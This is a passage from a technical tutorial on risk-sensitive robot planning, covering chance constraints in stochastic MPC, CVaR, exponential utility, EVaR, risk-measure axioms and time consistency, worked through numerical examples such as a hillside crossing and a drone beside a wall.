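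An MPC method is recursively feasible if having a plan at the first step guarantees having one at every later step. This is simple to prove without noise because, as *Stochastic MPC with Dynamic Feedback Gain Selection and Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (2020) explains, the rest of the old plan still works at the next step if it ends in a region where the robot can safely stay. Gaussian noise breaks this argument because it has no maximum, so a gust could always be large enough to carry the drone away from its old plan.

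Several remedies exist, each of which weakens the limit in some way. Like *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (2018), the 2020 paper puts a limit on a discounted sum of the violation probabilities and lets that limit change over time so that a plan always exists. Discounting makes a later crash count for less than an earlier one, as in value iteration.

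*Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback* (Hewing and Wabersich, 2018) instead applies the tightened constraints to a nominal path that continues from the previous plan, whatever the drone's measured position. The measurement still affects the commands through the cost function, but a gust can no longer make the constraints impossible to meet. The limit holds as calculated from the start, because that calculation already included unlucky runs in which the drone drifts to within 0.3 m of the wall. *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (Knaup and Tsiotras, 2024) uses covariance steering to obtain a similar guarantee for vehicles whose dynamics change over time, and keeps the problem convex so that a solver can run in real time.

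*Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires* (2025) still describes it as difficult to guarantee both that the limit is met and that a plan exists at every step when the noise is unbounded. One of the backup schemes it discusses uses a penalty function and does not require the noise to be independent or Gaussian. A drone beside a wall seems to need some backup rule whatever the theory guarantees. A sensible rule is to take the lowest-risk action whenever no action meets the limit, which here means accepting a risk of 0.19%.

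### Obstacles and the time between steps

Convex methods require the straight line between any two permitted points to stay inside the permitted region. An obstacle in the middle breaks this condition, because the vehicle can pass on either side and a line between the two sides can cross the obstacle. If the obstacle is a triangle, the vehicle has to be beyond at least one of its three faces at each step. Choosing one face per step gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations over ten steps, and each combination is a convex problem.

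Ono, Williams and Blackmore search these combinations by branch and bound, which, like heuristic search, uses optimistic estimates of the objective to rule out whole groups of options at once. Within a combination, the vehicle must stay beyond one particular face of an obstacle with the required probability. This is cautious, since a vehicle that drifts back across the line of that face may still be clear of the obstacle. The planner also accepts a different probability limit for each kind of failure. In their example, the passenger of a small automated aircraft allows a 1% chance of missing the itinerary but only a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone.

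These constraints apply only at the time steps. A drone flying at 5 m/s with one-second steps could be in front of a thin wall at one step and behind it at the next, and the plan would count as safe. Noise can also carry a vehicle into a wall and back between two steps. If the 0.173 m disturbance acts as a continuous random walk during the step, a drone that is 0.2 m from the wall at both ends has a 7% chance of having touched it in between.

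Shorter steps help, but the union bound requires wider margins for them. With 100 steps instead of ten, each step's equal share of the 1% is 0.01%, and the margin for σ = 0.2 m grows from 0.62 to 0.74 m. With 1,000 steps, it is 0.85 m. Adding steps hardly changes the drone's real risk, because a drone beyond the wall at one instant is almost certainly still there a hundredth of a second later. Ono, Williams and Blackmore calculate that if all N violations happen together, the true risk is only Δ/N.

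### When the noise isn't Gaussian

The margin of 3.09σ depends on the far end of the bell curve, where there is little data to check it. If the planner knows only the mean and the variance, it can use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution:

chance of an error of at least kσ in one direction ≤ 1/(1 + k²)

For a risk of 0.1%, k has to be √999, or 31.6. With σ = 0.2 m, the margin grows from 0.62 to 6.3 m, which would keep the robot from passing through most gaps.

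The figure is so large because it has to cover a distribution in which the drone is 6.3 m off course 0.1% of the time and 6 mm off course in the other direction the rest of the time. A motor that nearly always works but occasionally fails completely could behave somewhat like this. If the planner assumed a Gaussian and kept a margin of 3.09σ, the risk could be as high as 9.5% instead of the intended 0.1%.

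Knowing more about the error distribution allows a narrower margin. A moment is the average of a power of the error. For a Gaussian, the fourth moment is 3σ⁴, so errors larger than kσ can make up at most 3/k⁴ of all cases. Otherwise, they alone would raise the fourth moment above 3σ⁴. The sixth moment, 15σ⁶, similarly gives a bound of 15/k⁶.

| What the planner knows about the error | Margin at δ = 0.1% | With σ = 0.2 m |
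|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | 31.6σ | 6.32 m |
| Also the fourth moment, if equal to a Gaussian's | 7.4σ | 1.48 m |
| Also the sixth moment, if equal to a Gaussian's | 5.0σ | 0.99 m |
| The whole distribution is Gaussian | 3.09σ | 0.62 m |

MIT News' *Charting a safe course through a highly uncertain environment* describes a 2022 planner that uses higher moments to handle obstacles with uncertain positions and shapes. In one simulation, an underwater vehicle reached its goal at least 99% of the time. Planning took between a few seconds and a few minutes, too long for a drone that has to react to a gust. Higher moments are also hard to estimate because they depend mostly on rare, large errors that a short test flight may not include.

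Risk allocation matters more when less is known about the distribution. *Distributionally Robust Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (Renganathan, Pilipovsky and Tsiotras, 2022) allocates risk so that the limit holds for every distribution in a set defined by its moments. If only the mean and variance are known, giving the two tight steps 0.4% each would cut their margin from 6.3 to 3.2 m, but the other eight steps would each have 0.025% left and need 12.6 m of clearance.

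### Planning against samples

Sampling avoids assumptions about the shape of the noise. The planner draws disturbance sequences, or scenarios, and looks for a path that crashes in few or none of them. But because the planner fits its path to those scenarios, the path can pass just clear of the bottom in 20 sampled scenarios and still hit it in the next one, as the submarine's 8.5% failure rate shows.

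A check with fresh scenarios doesn't have this problem. If the true risk were 1%, the chance of 299 new scenarios in a row without a crash would be just under 5%. A clean result therefore supports a risk below 1% with 95% confidence. Supporting a risk below 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 scenarios without a crash.

Sampling is still attractive for problems with contact and friction, where a linear model would be badly wrong. Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty*, simulated a robot arm that pushes an object into a partly filled slot whose position it can only estimate. At each step, the controller tries random variations on its current plan, simulates each with a sample of possible slot positions, and favours those with low cost and adequate clearance. It judges clearance by the average over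 the worst samples, a form of CVaR. With the most cautious setting, the arm succeeded in 82% of trials without violating the contact limits. A version with little risk aversion succeeded in 55%, and a planner with an ordinary chance constraint in 50%. The chance-constrained planner relied on a single best estimate of the slot's position, so its lower success rate may be partly due to that estimate rather than to the chance constraint.

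Enwerem and colleagues prove that an exact solution to their problem would keep each plan safe with at least 95% probability at that setting, but they note that the sampled controller doesn't guarantee this. They extend the guarantee to repeated planning with the union bound, which at 95% per plan no longer guarantees anything after 20 plans. Guaranteeing 99% safety over 20 plans would require 99.95% for each, and checking a single plan at that level would take about 6,000 new scenarios without a failure.

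## Measures that give more weight to the worst outcomes

A chance constraint limits the probability of failure, however severe the failures are. If a scratched casing and a wrecked robot both count as failures, a 1% bound permits either one equally often. A risk measure depends on the whole distribution of costs, so a worse accident can raise it. A worse accident can also raise the mean, but most of the measures below give extra weight to the runs with the highest costs.

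To apply them to the hillside, suppose that a fall adds a penalty of 50 minutes to the route's time. The ledge's total is then 4 minutes with probability 92% and 54 minutes with probability 8%. The bank's total is 11 or 61 minutes, and the road's is 12 or 62. The means are 8, 12 and 12.05 minutes, so a planner that minimises expected cost takes the ledge. It would switch to the road only if the penalty exceeded 101 minutes, so at 50 any move away from the ledge is due to the risk measure.

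### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

The value at risk (VaR) at tail fraction α is the lowest cost that the robot exceeds with probability at most α. At α = 10%, it is 4 minutes for the ledge, 11 for the bank and 12 for the road. The ledge's 8% chance of a fall is within the 10% that the measure leaves out, so the ledge's VaR would be 4 minutes even if the cost of a fall were 50 years.

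Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. On the ledge, the worst tenth of crossings consists of all the falls (8%) and some ordinary crossings (2%), so the CVaR is (0.08 × 54 + 0.02 × 4)/0.10 = 44 minutes. The bank has a CVaR of 21 minutes and the road 12.5, so the planner takes the road.

| Tail fraction α | VaR: ledge, bank, road | Choice | CVaR: ledge, bank, road | Choice |
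|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4, 11, 12 | Ledge | 44, 21, 12.5 | Road |
| 5% | 54, 11, 12 | Bank | 54, 31, 13 | Road |
| 1% | 54, 61, 12 | Road | 54, 61, 17 | Road |
| 0.05% | 54, 61, 62 | Ledge | 54, 61, 62 | Ledge |

Requiring the VaR at α to be at most c is the same as imposing a chance constraint that the cost exceeds c with probability at most α. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone give an example of how minimising VaR can go wrong. One controller has costs of 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. Another has costs of 1, 1.99 and an enormous value with the same probabilities. At α = 30%, VaR is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so the planner picks the second despite its 20% chance of an enormous cost. Majumdar and Pavone also report that in 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines for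 market risk.

For a route that takes t minutes and has a probability p of a fall, the CVaR is

t + 50 · min(1, p/α)

When α is at least p, this is the same as an expected cost with a failure penalty of 50/α minutes. At α = 10% the effective penalty is 500 minutes, which is why the planner chooses the road. CVaR differs more from a penalty when costs vary widely, as on a route where the robot never falls but sometimes loses an hour in mud.

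### How extreme caution leads back to the ledge

At α = 0.05%, CVaR selects the ledge, which has 80 times the road's risk, even though a smaller α is meant to produce more risk-averse choices. The worst 0.05% of crossings on every route are all falls, so each route's CVaR is the cost of a fall on that route. Once α is below the failure probability, CVaR no longer depends on how likely failure is. The ledge's CVaR would still be 54 minutes if the chance of a fall were 50%.

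CVaR selects the road for α between 0.12% and 49%, and the ledge outside that range. As α decreases, the switch from the road to the ledge occurs slightly before α reaches the road's failure probability of 0.1%. For very small α, the ledge has the lowest CVaR because a fall there wastes only 4 minutes of travel, compared with 12 on the road. If the total cost of a fall were the same everywhere, the three routes would tie at these values of α, and CVaR would give no reason to avoid the ledge.

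*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives a driving example in which the possible collisions actually differ in severity. A car travelling at 15 m/s approaches pedestrians on the pavement. If it keeps its speed, it has a 0.1% chance of hitting someone who steps into the road, with a severity of 225 (the square of the speed at impact). If it slows gently, the severity drops to 175, but the chance of a collision rises to 1% because some pedestrians think the car is giving way and cross.

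The average severity is 0.225 for keeping speed and 1.75 for slowing. With a tail fraction α below about 0.13%, however, CVaR ranks slowing as less risky, because it makes the collision 22% less severe. Slowing also makes the collision ten times as likely, but this has almost no effect on the ranking. Both options are poor, since the car could avoid a collision altogether by braking hard or moving a metre to the side. Still, the example shows that an engineer who lowers α to be careful may get a more dangerous ranking.

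To avoid this, α has to be larger than the failure probabilities the planner needs to compare. Such an α is hard to choose when nobody knows those probabilities well, or when they vary greatly between decisions.

### Exponential cost

Another approach replaces each total cost with e^(θ · cost) and minimises the average. The risk parameter θ is positive for a risk-averse robot, and larger values make high costs count for more. To convert the average back into minutes, the planner computes the certainty equivalent:

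(1/θ) · ln E[e^(θ · cost)]

A certainty equivalent is the sure cost that the planner rates as equal to the gamble. *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria* (Smith and Chapman, 2021) describes it as the most that a rational risk-averse actor would pay for insurance against the uncertain outcome.

Howard and Matheson applied this criterion to MDPs in 1972, in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. They used value iteration for tasks of limited length and policy iteration, which alternately evaluates a policy and improves it, for tasks without an end. Dynamic programming stays simple because

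e^(θ · (spent + remaining)) = e^(θ · spent) · e^(θ · remaining)

The cost already spent multiplies every option by the same factor, so it can't change which option is best. The planner doesn't have to track it, and the Bellman equation needs only one change, from adding the cost of an action to multiplying by its exponential:

V(s) = min over a of e^(θ · C(s, a)) · Σ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′)

with V = 1 at the goal.

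Koenig and Simmons show how other utility functions lose this property. Their example is an agent that rates a total cost by its square root, which makes it risk-seeking. It can accept a certain cost of 0.48 or take an even chance of 0.10 or 1.00. If it has already incurred a cost of 0.10, it should gamble, but if it has incurred 1.00, it should accept the certain cost. Because the best action depends on the cost already incurred, the planner has to include that cost in the state. *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* solves the general case by extending the state in this way. According to Koenig and Simmons, only linear and exponential functions make the extension unnecessary.

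On the hillside, the certainty equivalents in minutes are:

| θ per minute | Ledge | Bank | Road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.1 | 12.3 | 12.1 | Ledge |
| 0.1 | 29.5 | 24.7 | 13.4 | Road |
| 0.6 | 49.8 | 54.5 | 50.5 | Ledge |

The planner chooses the road for θ between about 0.03 and 0.55, and the ledge otherwise. The reversal at high θ has much the same cause as before. When θ is large, the certainty equivalent is close to

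t + 50 − ln(1/p)/θ

so a low failure probability takes only ln(1/p)/θ minutes off the cost of a fall. That term is 6.9/θ for the road and 2.5/θ for the ledge. The road's advantage of 4.4/θ has to outweigh its 8 extra minutes, and it no longer does once θ exceeds 4.4/8 = 0.55. As θ grows without limit, the criterion approaches planning for the worst possible outcome, however unlikely.

### When the exponential becomes infinite

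Retrying a failed action can also make the expected exponential cost infinite. The earlier gripper, which takes a minute per attempt and fails 90% of the time, needs 10 minutes on average to succeed. Each additional failure multiplies the probability by 0.9 and the exponential cost by e^θ, so the expected exponential cost is finite only if 0.9 · e^θ is below 1, or θ is below 0.105. At θ = 0.1, the certainty equivalent is already 30 minutes.

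At θ = 0.25, a gripper that fails 90% of the time and one that fails 80% of the time both have infinite exponential costs, so the planner can't rank one above the other, although the 80% gripper is clearly better. Koenig and Simmons point out that a very risk-averse agent may not even prefer reaching the goal to missing it. A program that just solves the equation for V can do even worse. For the 90% gripper it gets V = −0.83, which is impossible for an average of positive numbers, and a planner that minimizes V would favor that gripper. The program therefore has to check for loops with infinite exponential cost.

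Large penalties also cause a numerical problem. Patton, Jeong and colleagues note in *A Distributional Framework for Risk-Sensitive End-to-End Planning in Continuous MDPs* that calculating this criterion is prone to overflow. With θ = 0.1 and a fall costing 10,000 minutes, the program would have to compute e^1000, but standard double-precision arithmetic can't store numbers above about e^709. Working with logarithms avoids the overflow.

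Discounting makes the best policy depend on time again. Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, explain that the value of a state at one risk parameter then depends on the values of later states at a smaller one. If a cost n steps ahead is weighted by βⁿ, the effective risk parameter at that step is θ · βⁿ. Suppose that θ is 0.1, β is 0.9 and crossing the hillside is a single action. The best plan is to take the road if the robot reaches the hillside within 11 steps and the ledge if it arrives later, even though the danger is the same. Their algorithms find a nearly optimal policy that varies with time for a limited number of steps and then stays fixed.

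### Choosing the risk parameter

For small θ, the certainty equivalent is roughly the mean plus θ/2 times the variance, which is easier to interpret. The ledge's cost has a variance of 184, so the approximation gives 8.9 minutes at θ = 0.01, close to the true 9.1. At θ = 0.1 it gives 17.2, but the true value is 29.5. Smith and Chapman argue that exponential utility is harder to interpret, and its parameter harder to set, where the approximation doesn't hold. An owner can understand CVaR's parameter without knowing the mathematics, though Smith and Chapman add that choosing it still involves a trade-off. In their worked example, the decision that minimises CVaR at one α is suboptimal at every other α.

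In *Risk-Averse Planning and Plan Assessment for Marine Robots*, Mohammadi Kashani, John and colleagues (2024) draw many values at random instead of committing to one, generate a plan for each with Koenig and Simmons's method, and run the plans in a more detailed simulator. For an underwater inspection robot, the shortest plan took 293 seconds on average with a variance of 1.92, and the plan they considered safest took 294 seconds with a variance of 0.02. Timing hardly distinguishes the plans, since even the larger variance means a standard deviation of only 1.4 seconds. A better reason to take a longer route is to avoid a narrow gap between tanks, where the robot might collide.

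At moderate settings, which measure a planner uses may matter less than whether it uses one. Patton and colleagues simulated a robot whose shortest path led through a zone of very noisy motion. The risk-neutral version went through the zone, while the versions that used exponential cost, mean plus variance, or CVaR all went around it.

### Entropic value at risk

Entropic value at risk (EVaR) uses exponential costs but has a tail fraction as its parameter. It starts from a bound that holds for every positive θ:

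chance that the cost reaches c ≤ E[e^(θ · cost)] / e^(θ · c)

Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for c gives c = (1/θ) · ln(E[e^(θ · cost)]/α). EVaR is the lowest value of this expression over all positive θ, so the user does not have to choose θ.

EVaR is never lower than CVaR at the same α. At α = 10%, EVaR is 52.4 minutes for the ledge, 47.8 for the bank and 33.6 for the road. At 1%, it is 54, 61 and 49.4. The planner takes the road in both cases. Because EVaR is more cautious than CVaR, it reaches the worst case sooner as α decreases. The planner returns to the ledge when α falls below 0.47% under EVaR, compared with 0.12% under CVaR.

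### Keeping the total under a limit

A robot with a deadline may only need to keep its total cost within a limit. The threshold criterion maximises the probability of doing so. It is a form of expected utility in which a run scores 1 if it stays within the limit and 0 otherwise.

| Limit | Best route | Probability of staying within it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to under 11 minutes | Ledge | 92% |
| 11 to under 12 minutes | Bank | 98% |
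| 12 to under 54 minutes | Road | 99.9% |
| 54 minutes or more | Ledge | 100% |

The last row makes no sense as a safety rule, because a run in which the robot falls off the ledge can still count as a success under a 54-minute limit. The owner can prevent this by counting every fall as over the limit, regardless of the time.

Hou and colleagues include the remaining budget in the state, which turns the task into maximising the probability of reaching the goal. One of their algorithms works upwards from a budget of zero and finds the best policy for every limit up to a chosen maximum. A delivery robot could then switch policies without planning again if a customer changed the deadline halfway.

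### Six axioms for a robot's risk measure

To try to narrow the choice, Majumdar and Pavone propose six axioms that any sensible risk measure should satisfy. They express all costs in money and imagine an agency that certifies robots. Before a robot may operate, its owner must deposit enough money to cover what might go wrong, and the risk measure sets the deposit.

1. **Monotonicity.** If one robot never costs more than another, whatever happens, its deposit must not be larger. Adding the variance to the mean breaks this rule. For four equally likely outcomes, costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a total of 3.75, while costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4 give 3.44. The planner would choose the second set, although it is never cheaper and sometimes dearer.
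2. **Translation invariance.** A certain extra cost, such as a fixed toll, raises the deposit by exactly that amount.
3. **Positive homogeneity.** If every cost doubles, so does the deposit.
4. **Subadditivity.** The deposit for two robots together is at most the sum of their separate deposits, since one may do well when the other fails. VaR breaks this rule. At 10% it is 4 minutes for one robot on the ledge, but 58 for two that fall independently, because the chance of at least one fall is 15.4%.
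5. **Comonotone additivity.** If two robots' costs always rise and fall together, neither offsets the other, so the joint deposit is exactly the sum.
6. **Law invariance.** Two tasks with the same probabilities of the same costs need the same deposit, whatever events cause those costs.

Measures that satisfy all six axioms are called distortion risk metrics. Each is a weighted average of CVaRs at different tail fractions. The class includes the mean, which is the CVaR at α = 100%, and the worst case, which is the limit as α approaches 0. Measures that satisfy the first four axioms are called coherent, and each equals the highest expected cost over some set of probability distributions, which connects them to robust planning. EVaR is coherent but fails comonotone additivity. Exponential cost, measured by its certainty equivalent, satisfies only monotonicity, translation invariance and law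 invariance. Majumdar and Pavone list only law invariance for mean plus variance, but it is also translation invariant, because adding a constant to the cost raises the mean by that constant and leaves the variance unchanged.

The axioms do not rule out the reversal on the hillside, since CVaR at 0.05% satisfies all six and still selects the ledge. A mixture of CVaR levels can avoid the reversal. Equal weights on CVaR at 10% and at 0.05% give 49 minutes for the ledge, 41 for the bank and 37.25 for the road, because the 10% part still depends on how likely a fall is. The axioms do not determine the weights, so the owner must choose them.

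### Objections to the axioms

Majumdar and Pavone have doubts about two axioms, subadditivity and comonotone additivity. A humanoid robot may have one cost for leaning too far and another for looking away from its target. It can't do one task without the other, so comparing their joint risk with their separate risks has no clear meaning. They suggest the axioms suit high-level decisions better than low-level control.

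The argument for positive homogeneity that scaling all costs only changes the currency seems weak. Exponential cost handles a change of currency correctly if the owner converts θ along with the costs. It violates positive homogeneity when the losses really are larger and θ is unchanged, and an owner may want it to. Suppose two robots cross the same icy ledge and always fall on the same days. At θ = 0.1, the certainty equivalent is 29.5 minutes for one robot and 82.7 for the pair, well over double. An owner who could afford to replace one robot but not two might want the pair's risk weighted this heavily, but doing so violates both positive homogeneity and comonotone additivity.

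Law invariance is a problem when some probabilities are better supported than others, because it requires the same deposit for an 8% risk measured over thousands of crossings as for an 8% risk that someone guessed. Most of the results in Wongpiromsarn's *Risk-Aware Rulebooks* require only monotonicity, so they also allow VaR.

### Does risk aversion belong in the cost?

A defender of expected utility would say that if a fall is worse than losing 50 minutes, the owner should raise the hillside planner's cost for a fall and still take the ordinary average, instead of adopting a new measure. In theoretical support, Koenig and Simmons state that an agent who accepts a few simple axioms should maximise expected utility.

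Under one of those axioms, independence, a preference between two options should not change when both are mixed with the same third outcome in the same proportion. CVaR can violate it. At α = 10%, a robot at the foot of the hill prefers the road, with a CVaR of 12.5 minutes, to the ledge, with a CVaR of 44. Now suppose that it must choose in the morning, when there is a 15% chance that it will have to cross, and that staying at home takes no time. The CVaR is then 10 minutes with the ledge and 12.1 with the road, so it plans to take the ledge. An expected-utility planner would make the same choice at both times, because the 85% chance of staying at home is common to both plans.

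Majumdar and Pavone object that adjusting costs until a robot behaves well can turn into "cost function hacking" and produce irrational behaviour. They also doubt that a passenger would be reassured that a car doesn't crash on average. But the passenger's worry is mostly that the average gives too little weight to a crash, and a higher crash cost would correct that. They add that people's choices in experiments often depart from expected utility, but this doesn't settle how a robot should decide.

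Planning with CVaR still requires assigning a cost to a fall. If that cost were only 10 minutes, CVaR at 10% would be 12.0 for the ledge and 12.1 for the road, and the planner would take the ledge. For a single kind of catastrophe, expected utility therefore seems the better guide, since it needs only that cost, while CVaR also needs a tail fraction. The case for tail measures is stronger when costs vary widely and the owner has limited reserves, which is closer to the situation of the banks that popularized them.

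### What a limit on each measure promises

Minimising a risk measure doesn't guarantee that the probability of catastrophe is below any particular level, because even the best plan may be dangerous. Setting a limit on the measure can guarantee this, provided that a catastrophe has a cost above the limit. Suppose that any run with a fall has a total cost of at least 50 minutes, that no run has a negative cost, and that the owner sets a limit of 20 minutes.

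| Measure kept to 20 minutes | Highest possible chance of a fall |
|---|---|
| Mean | 40% |
| VaR at 10% | 10% |
| Exponential cost, θ = 0.1 | 4.3% |
| CVaR at 10% | 4% |
| EVaR at 10% | 0.06% |

For the mean, the chance of a fall is at most 20/50, or 40%, since falls alone would otherwise push the average above 20. CVaR multiplies this bound by α, which gives 4%. A larger penalty for falling tightens the other bounds but leaves the VaR bound at 10%. EVaR gives the strongest assurance, but it would rule out the road, whose EVaR is 33.6 minutes. The threshold criterion bounds the chance of a fall directly. If every fall counts as over the limit, that chance is at most one minus the probability that the planner returns.

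These bounds apply only if the model's probabilities are right and the limit is no higher than the penalty assigned to a fall. A seemingly strict limit of 60 minutes on CVaR at 0.05% would permit the ledge even if every crossing ended in a fall.

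## Controlling tail risk over a sequence of actions

The CVaR figures for the hillside treated the crossing as a single gamble. A planner that chooses one action at a time also needs to know how the CVaR of the whole task depends on the CVaR of the rest of the task after each action. This relationship is more complicated for CVaR than for an average.

### A plan that stops being best halfway

Suppose that the robot first has to drive along a track to the hillside. Usually this takes almost no time, but 5% of the time the robot loses 60 minutes in mud. It then crosses by the ledge or the road, with the same 50-minute penalty for a fall as before. (The bank is never the best choice here.)

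If the planner minimises expected cost, it can handle the two cases separately:

average total = 0.95 × (average cost if on time) + 0.05 × (60 + average cost after a delay)

Lowering either average lowers the total, so the choice that is best in each case on its own is also best for the total. Here the ledge is best in both cases, averaging 8 minutes against 12.05. The Bellman equation relies on this property at every step.

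CVaR doesn't split in this way. Every delayed run takes at least 64 minutes, so with a tail fraction α of 10%, all delayed runs fall in the worst tenth. They make up half of that tenth, and the worst on-time runs make up the rest.

| Route if on time | Route after a delay | CVaR of the total at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Ledge | Ledge | 61.0 |
| Ledge | Road | 63.0 |
| Road | Ledge | 40.5 |
| Road | Road | 42.5 |

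The best plan takes the road if the robot is on time and the ledge if it is delayed. Every delayed run is in the worst tenth regardless of how the crossing goes, so delayed runs affect the CVaR only through their average cost, which is lower on the ledge.

Now suppose the robot does get stuck for an hour and then recalculates. The 10% CVaR of the remaining travel time is 44 minutes by the ledge and 12.5 minutes by the road, so it switches to the road, even though the original plan had already allowed for the delay. A criterion is time-consistent if the plan that is best at the start stays best by the same criterion later. Expected cost is time-consistent, but static CVaR, which is computed once on the total cost, is not.

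A robot that recalculates always ends up on the road. Measured from the start, its CVaR is 42.5 minutes, 2 minutes more than the best plan's. But the chance of a fall is 0.5% under the best plan and only 0.1% on the road. Many owners would therefore prefer the robot that recalculates, since it is hard to justify taking a more dangerous route just because the robot is late.

### Carrying the accumulated cost

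One remedy is to keep the original plan and give the robot enough memory to follow it. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott published a method of this kind in 2011. These methods use another formula for CVaR:

CVaR = min over z of [ z + (1/α) · E[max(cost − z, 0)] ]

For a fixed threshold z, the expectation is the average amount by which the cost exceeds z. Dynamic programming can minimise it if the state includes the cost so far. The planner repeats this for different thresholds and keeps the threshold with the lowest result.

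In the example, the best threshold is 12 minutes. If the robot is on time, its average overshoot is 3.36 minutes by the ledge and 0.05 by the road, so it takes the road. If it has already lost an hour, the averages are 56 and 60.05 minutes, so it takes the ledge. As long as the robot remembers the threshold and its elapsed time, it has no reason to change the plan.

*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) notes that this approach is correct but that many researchers consider it inefficient, because the accumulated cost is continuous. On the hillside, rounding to whole minutes would give about 115 values for each location, which is manageable. A long mission with finely measured energy use would need far more. The planner also has to solve the problem again for each tail fraction α.

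### Applying the measure afresh at each step

Another remedy changes the criterion so that it is consistent by construction. Nested CVaR replaces the average in the Bellman equation with a CVaR over the possible next states:

V(s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + CVaR of V(s′) ]

Andrzej Ruszczyński developed dynamic programming with risk measures of this kind in 2010. With them, the value of a state depends only on what can follow it, so the robot needs no extra memory. At the hillside, it takes the road whether or not it was delayed.

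Nested CVaR can be too cautious because its caution compounds over steps. Suppose a robot has a 10% chance of slipping, and a slip leads to a fall 10% of the time, so the chance of a fall is 1%. If a fall carries a penalty of 50 minutes, static CVaR at 10% is 5 minutes. Nested CVaR first evaluates the state after a slip. The worst tenth of outcomes there are all falls, so the state has a value of 50 minutes. One step earlier, the worst tenth of outcomes are all slips, each with a value of 50 minutes, so the result is again 50 minutes, the same as if a fall were certain.

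Nested CVaR can multiply the weight of a bad outcome by up to 1/α at each step. Pariente and Indelman (2026) point out in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* that the error bounds for nested CVaR planners also grow as 1/α raised to the number of steps. With α = 10% and five steps, this is a factor of 100,000.

Nested CVaR can also be less cautious than static CVaR. If the planner models the ledge crossing as one action, the CVaR at 10% is 44 minutes. If it models the four steps separately, nested CVaR raises the chance of a fall at each step from 2.06% to 20.6%, and the nested value is 34 minutes. The value depends on how finely the modeller divides the crossing, even though the danger is the same. This makes nested CVaR hard to explain to an owner, since it is no longer the average over the worst tenth of any particular set of outcomes.

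### Carrying the tail fraction

A third remedy returns to static CVaR but tracks something other than the accumulated cost. In the delay example, the lowest CVaR was 40.5 minutes, the average of 68 minutes (the mean of all delayed runs) and 12.95 minutes (the mean of the worst 5.3% of on-time runs). If a branch has probability p and supplies a share ζ of the worst fraction α of all runs, the branch's own tail fraction is α · ζ/p. This is 0.1 × 0.5/0.05, or 100%, for the delayed branch and 0.1 × 0.5/0.95, or 5.3%, for the on-time branch.

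In 2015 Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed adding this running tail fraction to the state. The planner works backward from the end of the task, computing the best value for each combination of state and tail fraction. The tail fraction always lies between 0 and 1, so the same grid works for any task, whereas an accumulated cost can grow without limit. One table also seemed to give the best policy for every starting value of α. In the delay example, the method finds the right plan.

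Several groups built on this method, and one applied it to motion planning for automated vehicles. In 2023, Hau and colleagues proved that the method can fail to find the best policy no matter how fine the grid is, contrary to what researchers had generally accepted.

### The counterexample

Their counterexample uses rewards, so higher numbers are better and CVaR is the average over the lowest fraction α of rewards. Suppose that α is 50% and that the robot starts in state A or state B with equal probability. In B it receives 10. In A it has two options:

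- gamble, which gives −50 with probability 40% and 100 with probability 60%
- pass, which gives 0

If the robot gambles, it receives −50 in 20% of all runs, 10 in 50% and 100 in 30%. The worst half of runs averages (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. If it passes, the worst half consists of the runs that start in A, which average 0. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, and the robot should pass.

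The method has to reach this answer through ζ, the share of the worst half that comes from A. Because α and the probability of A are both 50%, the tail fraction in A is also ζ. For a fixed policy, the correct share is the one that gives the lowest value:

CVaR = min over ζ of [ ζ · (CVaR in A at tail fraction ζ) + (1 − ζ) · 10 ]

For passing, the expression in brackets is 10 − 10ζ. For gambling, it is 10 − 60ζ up to ζ = 0.4 and 90ζ − 50 above that. Three values of ζ are enough to see the error.

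| Share ζ from A | Gamble | Pass | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The correct calculation picks an action first and then takes the minimum in its column. The minimums are −14 and 0, and the larger is 0. Chow and colleagues' method instead picks the better action separately for each ζ and then takes the minimum of the last column, which is 4. It replaces

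max over policies of min over ζ

with

min over ζ of max over actions.

The second expression is at least as large as the first, and sometimes larger. In this example it equals 4, although no policy achieves more than 0.

The swapped order lets the action change with ζ, as if the robot could pass when ζ is below 0.6 and gamble when it is above. No real robot can do this, because ζ is a weight in the calculation, not an event the robot can observe and respond to, and its correct value depends on the policy. A finer grid doesn't help, because the figure of 4 is exact.

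The method evaluates a fixed policy correctly because there is no maximum to swap. Hau and colleagues suspect this is why earlier work missed the mistake.

In this example the two actions tie at ζ = 0.6, so the planner might still pass by luck. In a second example from Hau and colleagues, with three actions, the method makes the wrong choice. At α = 50% it calculates a CVaR of 100, but the action it chooses has a true CVaR of 0, and another action would have given 50. They show that the loss can be arbitrarily large, and that such errors can occur at any α strictly between 0 and 1.

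A similar method for EVaR gives the wrong value even when the policy is fixed. With equally likely rewards of 1 and 0 and α = 75%, it gives 0.33, while the true EVaR is about 0.14. Hau and colleagues derive a formula that evaluates fixed policies correctly, but using it to choose a policy causes the same problem as with CVaR.

### Why value at risk escapes

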